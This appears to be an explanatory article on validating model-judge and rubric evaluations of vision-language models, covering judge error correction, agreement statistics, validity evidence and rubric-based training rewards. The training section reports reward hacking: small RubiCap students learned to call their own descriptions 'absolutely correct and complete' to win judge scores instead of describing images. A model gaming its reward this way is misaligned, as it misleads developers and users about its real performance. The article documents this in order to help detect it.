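Suppose the judge passes 95% of faithful answers and 40% of unfaithful ones, and reports 80% for one model and 84% for another. The corrected rates are

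(0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 73%

(0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 80%

Both models are worse than reported, and the gap between them is about 7 points instead of 4. The judge understates the gap because it passes so many unfaithful answers.

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and shows that the bias can raise or lower a model's score. The judge in this example overrates any model whose true rate is below 89% and underrates any model above that, because above 89% it wrongly fails more answers than it wrongly passes.

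The corrected rate needs a margin of error that includes the uncertainty about a and b. If the evaluator estimated them from 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful answers, and the judge then scored 1,000 answers from the first model, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the 73% a margin of about 9 points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample, so having the judge score more answers would narrow the margin only a little. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide whether adding more faithful or more unfaithful answers would narrow the margin faster.

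The comparison also assumes that a and b are the same for both models. This may well be false, since one model's inventions can be more plausible than another's. If the judge passes 60% of the second model's unfaithful answers instead of 40%, that model's true rate is (0.84 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 69%, which is lower than the first model's. The ranking reverses once b exceeds about 55% for the second model.

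*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data from text questions. The difference a − b measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a difference of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models on these questions led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

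To detect this, the evaluator has to label answers from every model in the comparison, so sharing error rates saves much less work. Fiedler recommends reporting a − b for each model, with a margin of error. If the margin for the difference between the models excludes zero, sharing isn't defensible. A margin that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because the sample may just be small. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses error rates from 164 labelled pairs to correct verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

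An alternative starts from people's pass rate for the model and uses the judge only to adjust it. For example, people might pass 70% of a labelled sample, while the judge passes 78% of the same sample and 80% of the remaining answers. The simplest version adds the 2-point difference between the judge's two pass rates to the 70%, giving 72%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version performed better with weak judges. But the method needs separate labels for each model, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the remaining answers.

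### Do judges keep the criteria apart?

A rubric's separate verdicts are of little use if the judge forms one overall impression of an answer and repeats it for every criterion. Comparing answer B ("Diving is prohibited here") with answer D, which quotes the sign but miscounts the boats, is a good test for this. D gives more visual detail and B makes no false claims, so a judge that applies each criterion separately should prefer D on visual detail and B on accuracy.

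*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such conflicts, with 425 image prompts that each have two responses. There are 299 open-ended prompts and 126 reasoning problems. Nine doctoral students in computer science practised on 20 examples and discussed their differences. Three of them then compared each pair of responses on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, clarity or absence of hallucination. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.72 on open-ended prompts and 0.81 on reasoning problems.

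Xiong and colleagues removed unclear cases, which left 1,425 human preferences on single criteria. In 782 pairs of criteria, people preferred one response on the first criterion and the other response on the second. The team tested 25 judges, asking each about one criterion at a time.

| Result | Open-ended answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini: average accuracy on a single criterion | 69.7% | 80.9% |
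| o4-mini: prompts with every criterion right | 32.8% | 53.2% |
| o4-mini: conflicts with both sides right | 43.1% | 65.8% |
| Best judge: conflicts with both sides right | 44.9% (GPT-4o) | 65.8% (o4-mini) |

o4-mini, an OpenAI model, got every criterion right more often than any other judge on both kinds of task. The 32.8% looks alarming, but most of it is multiplication again. Open-ended prompts have 3.3 criteria on average, and a judge that is right 69.7% of the time on each, with independent errors, would get all of them right about 30% of the time.

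Human raters sometimes preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. If o4-mini's errors were independent, it would get both sides of such a conflict right about 49% of the time on open-ended answers, but it did so only 43% of the time. On reasoning, the same calculation predicts 65%, almost exactly the actual figure. This is some evidence that o4-mini's overall impressions affect its verdicts on open-ended answers, but the effect is modest. Other judges did worse. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which varied its preferences most often on open-ended answers, preferred the same response on every criterion in a third of the prompts where people's preferences were split.

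The best judge also depends on the criterion. For hallucinations in open-ended answers, GPT-5 matched human judgments 75.7% of the time and o4-mini only 65.8%, although o4-mini had the higher average. LLaVA-Critic, an open model trained as a judge, did so 29.8% of the time, well below guessing. An evaluator who chose a judge by its average could easily pick the wrong one for K4, the pier criterion about false or invented details.

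These figures shouldn't be used to estimate how often judges err on ordinary answers, because Xiong and colleagues discarded every pair on which three strong judges agreed about the better response and mostly kept pairs with conflicts. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier. *Multi-Crit* provides better evidence for checking criteria separately than for any particular failure rate among current judges.

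### Graded scores

With scores from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes the size of the difference into account. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

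Suppose a person scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the judge puts the answers in the same order with the same spacing. The ICC is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.50) = 0.77, because the judge always scores one point higher. Another version of the ICC leaves out the 0.50, which is the variance between raters, and gives 1. Papers should state which version they use.

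A constant difference between judge and human scores doesn't matter if the scores are only used to compare models, though it would matter a great deal for a claim that answers average 4 out of 5. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) used five model judges to compare two ways of organising AI agents. The judges agreed poorly on absolute scores, mainly because some tended to give higher scores than others, but these differences cancelled out when each judge compared two versions of the same product.

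Judges that see the image usually differ from human raters by an amount that varies from answer to answer. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), three judges gave the same score as a person only 32–34% of the time on a scale from 1 to 5, and were off by at least two points 24–30% of the time. They also compressed the scale. Answers that a person scored 1 received an average of 1.9 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.7 from LLaVA-Critic and 3.0 from Phi-4, while those that a person scored 5 averaged between 4.0 and 4.3.

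Kumar and colleagues also calculated how uncertain each score was. They used half of the human-scored answers to learn how human scores relate to the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score. They then gave each remaining answer a range intended to contain the human score 90% of the time. The widest possible range, from 1 to 5, has a width of 4. For LLaVA-Critic, the results included:

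| Task | Correlation with human scores | Average width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Judging aesthetics (AesBench) | 0.40 | 2.08 |
| Chart questions (ChartQA) | 0.51 | 3.08 |
| Infographic questions (InfographicsVQA) | 0.41 | 3.50 |

Chart questions had the highest correlation of all 14 tasks, yet a typical range covered three quarters of the scale. A judge can therefore order answers better than chance even when its individual scores mean very little. However, the paper's title somewhat overstates how well the judge ranks answers, since a correlation of 0.51 still leaves many in the wrong order.

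Some of the uncertainty comes from the human scores. Only one person scored each of these answers, so an unusual human score counts as a judge error. On a captioning benchmark with scores averaged over at least three people, the same judge's average interval width fell from 3.05 to 0.68. But captioning is also a single, well-defined task, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better human scores.

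### When more than one rating is defensible

Suppose an answer about the pier adds that "the harbour looks quiet". One careful rater might pass it on K4 because the photograph shows no people, and another might fail it because a photograph can't show how quiet a place is. If raters must choose one verdict, their choice may depend more on habit than on any fault in the answer.

This can make the evaluator choose the wrong judge. In a set of 100 answers, 30 might be ambiguous in this way, and the raters might pass all 30. Judge X also passes those 30 but gets 10 of the clear cases wrong, so it agrees with the raters on 90% of answers. Judge Y gets every clear case right but fails the ambiguous ones, so it agrees on only 70%. If the raters could mark both verdicts as acceptable for the ambiguous answers, X would still have 90%, but Y would have 100%.

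*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking raters for every rating they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using the usual single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the fuller ratings. For most rubrics, it should be enough to add "either verdict is reasonable" as a third option and rewrite any criterion for which raters often choose it.

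Sometimes whole groups of people disagree with each other. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, collected ratings of 626 computer-generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American content and half with Chinese. The images came in matched pairs, such as a celebratory meal from each culture, with the same question for both. The questions were evaluative rather than factual, and five American and five mainland Chinese raters answered each one on a scale from 1 to 5.

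Within each group, the raters were fairly consistent. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with graded scales and any number of raters, was 0.86 for the American raters and 0.74 for the Chinese raters. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12, so images that one group rated highly tended to get slightly lower ratings from the other. The groups agreed on which culture each image showed, so they weren't failing to recognise the content.

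Six model judges seemed to favor the Chinese raters' scores on the Chinese images, where their average error was 0.94 points against the Chinese ratings and 1.83 against the American ones. This was true of both American and Chinese models. Much of the difference arose because the models gave a 1 or a 2 in only 6–16% of their ratings, while the American raters gave many of the Chinese images low scores. Telling the models to answer as an American somewhat reduced the lean towards the Chinese ratings but didn't remove it, and showing them examples of human ratings slightly increased it.

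The researchers deliberately included items that would divide Americans and Chinese people, so the correlation of −0.12 doesn't estimate how much the two groups disagree in general. The study also had only ten raters. But the result shows why high agreement within one group isn't enough to validate a judge for everyone. Averaging the groups' scores would hide the problem, because if one group gives a 1 and the other a 5, a judge that gives a 3 matches the average but agrees with neither group. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each group separately. This is unnecessary for counting the boats at a pier, but may be needed for criteria such as "appropriate" or "helpful".

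### Can the judge replace a human rater?

None of these statistics has a natural pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one based on whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 answers:

1. Leave out one rater. For each answer, compare how well the judge and that rater match the remaining raters.
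2. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge matches them at least as well as the omitted rater does, and the share on which the rater matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. The judge beats the rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
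4. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompt. In one of the two datasets with images, six raters scored photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six raters and GPT-4o beat none, although their correlations with the human scores were similar (0.73 and 0.67). The models passed on colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A judge that passes on average may therefore still be unfit to score some criteria.

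The basic test is too lenient when faults are rare. Suppose three experts correctly judge 100 answers, ten of which contain hallucinations. A judge that passes every answer matches the experts on 90, so its share is 0.90 against 1.00 for each expert. With the allowance of 0.2, its share only has to be significantly above 0.80, so it beats all three experts. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced data. Including more faulty answers in the sample also solves the problem.

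*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to projects in which different people rate different answers. It tests whether a mixed panel of people and a model agrees nearly as well as an all-human panel, and often needs only about 100 answers. Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the raters. If the raters and the judge all overlook the extra boat in D, both tests count the judge's error as agreement.

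## Showing that the scores mean what they are said to mean

A judge can agree with the human raters on every verdict and still produce a misleading score. Suppose the evaluator drops K4, the pier criterion against false or invented details, because it takes the most work to check. The judge and the raters might well agree on all 15 remaining verdicts (three criteria for each of five answers). A, B and D now pass every criterion, so the evaluator reports that 60% of the answers are accurate throughout. The true figure is 40%, because D still has the wrong number of boats, a mistake the rubric no longer covers even when everyone applies it correctly. Even with K4 in place, the evaluator can't detect a miscount by measuring agreement if the judge and the raters both make it.

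### Validity belongs to the conclusion

People who design exams and psychological tests call this the problem of validity. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity applies to interpretations of a test's scores and actions based on them, not to the test itself. For example, the 80% that an equivalence judge gives the pier answers supports a conclusion about the final answers but not about the whole responses.

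In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. They consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but want more clarity when people treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

Messick describes two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure, as the rubric without K4 does. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something the test isn't meant to measure affects the scores. This can make a test too easy, as when a model can work out the answer from the options without seeing the image, or too hard, as when a model reads the image correctly but loses points for badly formatted output.

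Whether an influence on a score is irrelevant depends on what the score is claimed to show. For example, knowing that many piers forbid diving helps a model answer the pier question. That knowledge distorts a score meant to measure how well the model reads images, but it is relevant if the claim is only that the model gives correct answers.

Michael Kane's argument-based approach turns this into a plan of work. The evaluator writes down the assumptions that lead from the score to the conclusion and looks for evidence where the argument most needs it. Suppose the conclusion is that people can rely on everything a model tells them about photographs of public places. It assumes that:

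1. The judge's verdicts on the criteria are right.
2. The criteria cover the mistakes that could mislead someone.
3. The scoring formula doesn't let good points hide a serious mistake.
4. The test photographs and questions resemble the ones people will use.
5. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.

Agreement with human raters is evidence mainly for the first assumption, and the others can easily be weaker. A list like this can also be incomplete. In his own example, Kane examined seven assumptions behind a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, but Messick points out that he left out the scoring formula. The total score let students make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another, and requiring a minimum score for each skill might have placed them better. Averaging rubric criteria also assumes that strength on one criterion can make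 up for weakness on another.

### Five kinds of evidence

The American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes testing guidelines jointly with two other professional bodies. AERA's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* lists five sources of validity evidence. For a rubric that scores answers about images, they might look like this:

| Source of evidence | What the evaluator should show | What would count against the score |
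|---|---|---|
| Content | The criteria cover the mistakes that matter to people who know the task | Reviewers find serious mistakes that no criterion covers |
| Response process | Scores fall without the image, and answers change to fit a swapped image | Most of the score survives without the image |
| Internal structure | Criteria for different qualities sometimes give different verdicts | Answers nearly always pass or fail everything together |
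| Relations to other measures | The score agrees with an independent measure and predicts failures in use | It tracks a text-only exam just as closely, or high scorers fail just as often in use |
| Consequences | Using the score has the intended effect | Developers raise the score while the answers get worse |

To check the rubric's content, it's better to give experts some real answers without the rubric, ask them to mark every mistake that matters, and count how many of those mistakes the criteria cover. If they mark 50 serious mistakes and the criteria cover 35, the rubric misses 30% of what it should penalise, however accurate the judge is. Asking experts whether the criteria look sensible is a weaker test, because K1 to K3 look sensible even without K4.

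Experts may also disagree about what the score should measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend settling this before building a scoring method. "Visual faithfulness", for example, could require only that everything a model says about an image is true, or also that the model leaves out nothing important. A radiologist can argue for one definition without knowing anything about model judges. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a loose idea to a scoring procedure.

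Evidence about the response process shows how the test-taker arrives at an answer. Psychologists can ask people to think aloud or can record their eye movements. For a model, removing or swapping the image is a better test than reading its written explanation. Some benchmarks also check the model's intermediate steps. Flecto's *Agentic-MME* (2026) summarises one with 418 tasks and more than 2,000 checkpoints for auditing how models use tools. A checkpoint can confirm that a model enlarged the right part of a picture, but not that the model based its answer on that part.

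Internal structure is easy to check once the verdicts are in. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers pass the criterion for the right conclusion and 60 pass the one for no false details. If the two criteria were unrelated, about 48 answers would pass both. Suppose human raters pass 50 answers on both, while the judge, with the same pass rate on each criterion, passes 60 on both. Every answer that the judge passes for its details then also passes for its conclusion, which suggests that the judge is basing both verdicts on one overall impression. The comparison with human raters matters because some criteria really are related. The evaluator should make this comparison using answers from a single model, since stronger models tend to do better on everything, which makes unrelated criteria look connected.

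The same problem affects comparisons with other measures. When the models range from weak to strong, scores from a visual rubric will probably correlate with scores on almost any difficult test. The evaluator should therefore check that they correlate more strongly with another measure of visual accuracy than with, say, a law exam. Unwanted correlations can also be more specific. For example, Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that scores on mathematical reasoning can depend on how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data.

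The comparison also needs enough models. *PerceptionRubrics* reports a correlation of 0.916 from only five models, which leaves the estimate very uncertain. With 25 models, the same correlation would have had a plausible range of about 0.82 to 0.96.

A harder test, and probably the most convincing one, is whether the scores predict failures in use. Suppose a benchmark marks 5% of one model's answers and 15% of another's as containing false details. After release, people could check 200 real answers from each model, with the users' permission, which would usually be enough to reveal a true gap of 10 points. If about 20% of both models' answers contain false details, the benchmark doesn't predict what users will get, even if every verdict in it was right.

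Consequences are the most disputed source of evidence. Some measurement specialists object that including them makes validity cover too much, since an accurate score can have bad effects. Messick answered that bad effects count against a score only when they come from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose a hospital drops a model because it misreads X-rays. This hurts the developer but doesn't count against the score. It would if the hospital dropped the model because the rubric rewards long answers and the model writes short ones. On this view, an evaluator doesn't have to defend every effect of a benchmark, but should treat an unexpected one as a reason to look for a flaw.

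### How many benchmarks provide evidence

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, including some that use images. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it measured.

| What the papers reported | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence or argument for validity | 53.4% |
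| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is higher than one might expect because it includes papers that merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Each of the more specific kinds of evidence appears in about a third of the papers. Exact matching remained the usual scoring method; 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part, compared with 17.1% for model judges.

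These figures are approximate. On the 46 papers that a second reviewer also read, the two reviewers' agreement averaged only 0.52 on a measure similar to kappa. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it provides little evidence about the newest benchmarks.

Wallach and colleagues answer objections they have heard from people who build benchmarks. One is that checking a scoring method against labelled data is enough. They reply that this covers only one narrow kind of validity. Another is that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". They think this isn't good enough now that people use the systems in so many real settings.

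A more serious objection is that few teams have the resources to gather all five kinds of evidence for every score. Bean and colleagues accept that some benchmarks won't meet every item on their checklist, and ask developers to explain the ones they skip. Wallach and colleagues admit that nobody can say exactly how much evidence is enough, but want more of it when the stakes are high. That seems right. A quick check of the judge is enough for a team choosing between two drafts of a prompt, but a hospital choosing a model to read scans needs more evidence.

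### When the rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric has the most direct effect when developers use it to train a model. The next two projects use a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model can then learn to exploit any gap in the rubric.

In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,248 questions about images from 17 sources. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about seven criteria for each question, using the image and the reference answer. Some criteria check statements about the image, while others check the reasoning or whether the response follows the instructions. "Pitfall" criteria describe mistakes the model should avoid. The judge, a large Qwen model, receives the response and the criteria but not the image.

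Let A be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = α × A + (1 − α) × (weighted share of criteria passed)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. A response that falls into a pitfall loses the credit for both. If the pier question had a pitfall criterion such as "does not mention people on the pier", C would get nothing for its correct "no". Even a judge without the photograph could apply that criterion, but Gemini would have had to anticipate the lifeguard.

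The training method is also meant to reward the right part of a response. When the judge can identify the sentence behind its verdict, only the text up to the end of that sentence gets credit. If a model reads the sign correctly and then miscounts the boats, it gets credit for the sign, and training does not directly reinforce the sentence about the boats.

The results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model are averages over two groups of benchmarks:

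| Model | General and academic questions | Maths, charts and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.63 | 58.56 |
| After training on worked examples | 64.93 | 58.45 |
| Then rewards for final answers only | 66.25 | 61.94 |
| Then rewards for answers and criteria | 68.04 | 62.45 |

Adding the rubric gained 1.79 points on the first group and 0.51 on the second, compared with rewarding final answers alone. Most of the gain on the first group made up for what the earlier training had lost, and the finished model is just 0.41 points ahead of the original. On MathVerse, one of the maths benchmarks, accuracy was 2.79 points lower with the rubric than with answer rewards alone.

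The method is mainly meant to reduce the model's false statements about images, but these benchmarks don't show whether it does, because they measure whether final answers are right. Tian and colleagues show two examples of improved reasoning, which are too few to establish a rate. Someone could test the claim by using a judge that sees the image to count false perception sentences before and after training, as Uppaal and colleagues did.

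*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026; first released in March, revised in September) applies the idea to detailed image descriptions. Five vision-language models describe each image, and so does the model being trained (the student). Gemini 2.5 Pro looks for details that appear in at least three of the five descriptions and that the student missed or got wrong. It turns each one into a yes/no criterion, weighted 1, 2 or 3 by how serious the failure is. A small text-only model then judges the student's new descriptions, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria passed.

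Using the commercial models to prepare criteria for 50,000 images cost only about $628, or just over a cent per image. The criteria need to be specific. With four general criteria, such as clarity and conciseness, the trained 3-billion-parameter student beat its original version in only 55.6% of comparisons, compared with 67.6% with criteria written for each image.

Huang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, in which a judge that could see the image compared each description with a reference and scored it from 0 to 10. To test both methods, they had GPT-4.1 choose between descriptions of new images by the trained and original students. They also used SPECS, an automatic measure that compares a description with its image and is meant to reward accurate detail.

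| Student size | RubiCap: preferred to original | RubiCap: change in SPECS | 0–10 reward: preferred to original | 0–10 reward: change in SPECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 70.8% | +6.1 | 67.2% | +5.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | 68.6% | +0.7 | 7.8% | −52.0 |
| 2 billion parameters | 61.6% | −2.9 | 9.0% | −44.9 |

With the 0–10 reward, the two smaller students learned to praise their own answers instead of describing the image. They typically wrote that the description was "absolutely correct and complete". The judge gave these outputs high scores even though it had the image. A developer looking only at the reward would have thought training was going well, but the comparison with the original model showed the failure immediately.

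RubiCap's results also needed more than one outside check. For the smallest student, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained version, but its SPECS score fell. It is unclear which result to believe, since model judges tend to prefer fuller descriptions and SPECS has problems too. SPECS gave another system's captions a score of 0.00, although GPT-4.1 preferred them to the original model's captions in 59.4% of comparisons. That score looks more like a fault in SPECS than a fair measure of the captions.

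For the largest student, human annotators provided better evidence. They compared RubiCap's descriptions with those of three other models and with captions written by people, and chose RubiCap's in 70% of the comparisons that included them. They preferred RubiCap's to those of a Qwen model with ten times as many parameters 61% of the time. But they found the human captions more precise about the number of objects, so those captions might still be better for someone who needs an accurate count of the boats at the pier, even though they lost overall.

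Huang and colleagues also tested whether RubiCap's descriptions were useful by training new vision-language models on them. These models averaged between 42.99 and 43.18 on nine benchmarks, while one trained on GPT-4V's descriptions averaged 41.75. The gain is modest, but none of those benchmarks was part of the reward.

Outside checks are necessary because training changes what a score means. Before training, naming the words on a sign suggests that the model describes images carefully. Afterwards, it may only show that the model has learned to satisfy that kind of criterion, as happened with the medical model that scored higher on its training rubric and much lower on physicians' criteria. Testing on new images doesn't solve this by itself if the same model writes the criteria and the same judge applies them. Several times during training, a developer should also have people or a different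 judge check some responses for mistakes that the training criteria don't cover. If the reward keeps rising while the outside score falls, the developer should stop training and fix the rubric.

### The evidence behind four recent benchmarks

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), released in November, tests models on questions about scientific images. The table compares it with three rubric benchmarks described earlier.

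| Benchmark | Scores against | Judge | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIALS-AA | Reference answers to 161 tasks | Model judge | Three runs per task; step-by-step records of models at work |
| GAMUT | About 15 checks per question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Web sources for most checks; revision by a trained team; same ranking from a second judge |
| Sixth Sense | Yes/no criteria written by people | Claude Opus 5, without the image | Three rounds of review; human score of 93.1%; over 95% agreement between judges |
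| *PerceptionRubrics* | About ten criteria per image | GPT-OSS-120B, without the image | Descriptions corrected by people; same order from a second judge; same order as human preferences for five models |

All three rubric benchmarks report agreement between judges, which is the easiest evidence to collect because it only requires running another model. This agreement supports only the first assumption in the argument, that the verdicts are right. The human reviews are evidence about content, and the comparison with human preferences is the only evidence in the table that uses an independent measure of the models.

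VIALS-AA gives a model credit for a task only if all three runs are correct. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solve about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but under this rule they score 63% and 45%. The rule suits a claim about reliability in scientific work, and it reduces the credit for lucky guesses. A model with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly would do so three times in a row on only 1.6% of tasks, unless it makes the same guess every time. But the rule doesn't make small leads meaningful, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's first-place lead of 103 tasks to GPT-6 Astra's 101.

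Records of how models worked through the tasks provide some evidence about the response process. One task asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot in a laboratory image, and the reference answer is 40–50 kDa (kilodaltons). GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image and answered correctly without measuring anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the spot against the scale and was also right. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and answered 50–70 kDa, apparently because it used the position of the printed label instead of the spot. The benchmark is meant to detect this kind of failure to read the image. If most wrong answers were of this kind, they would support the interpretation of the score, but wrong answers caused by formatting or missing background knowledge would count against it.

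A benchmark's description can also contain a claim that is easy to test. *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that models can't solve the tasks in this new Google benchmark from text alone. If so, models given the same prompts without the images should score close to zero, or close to chance on any multiple-choice tasks.
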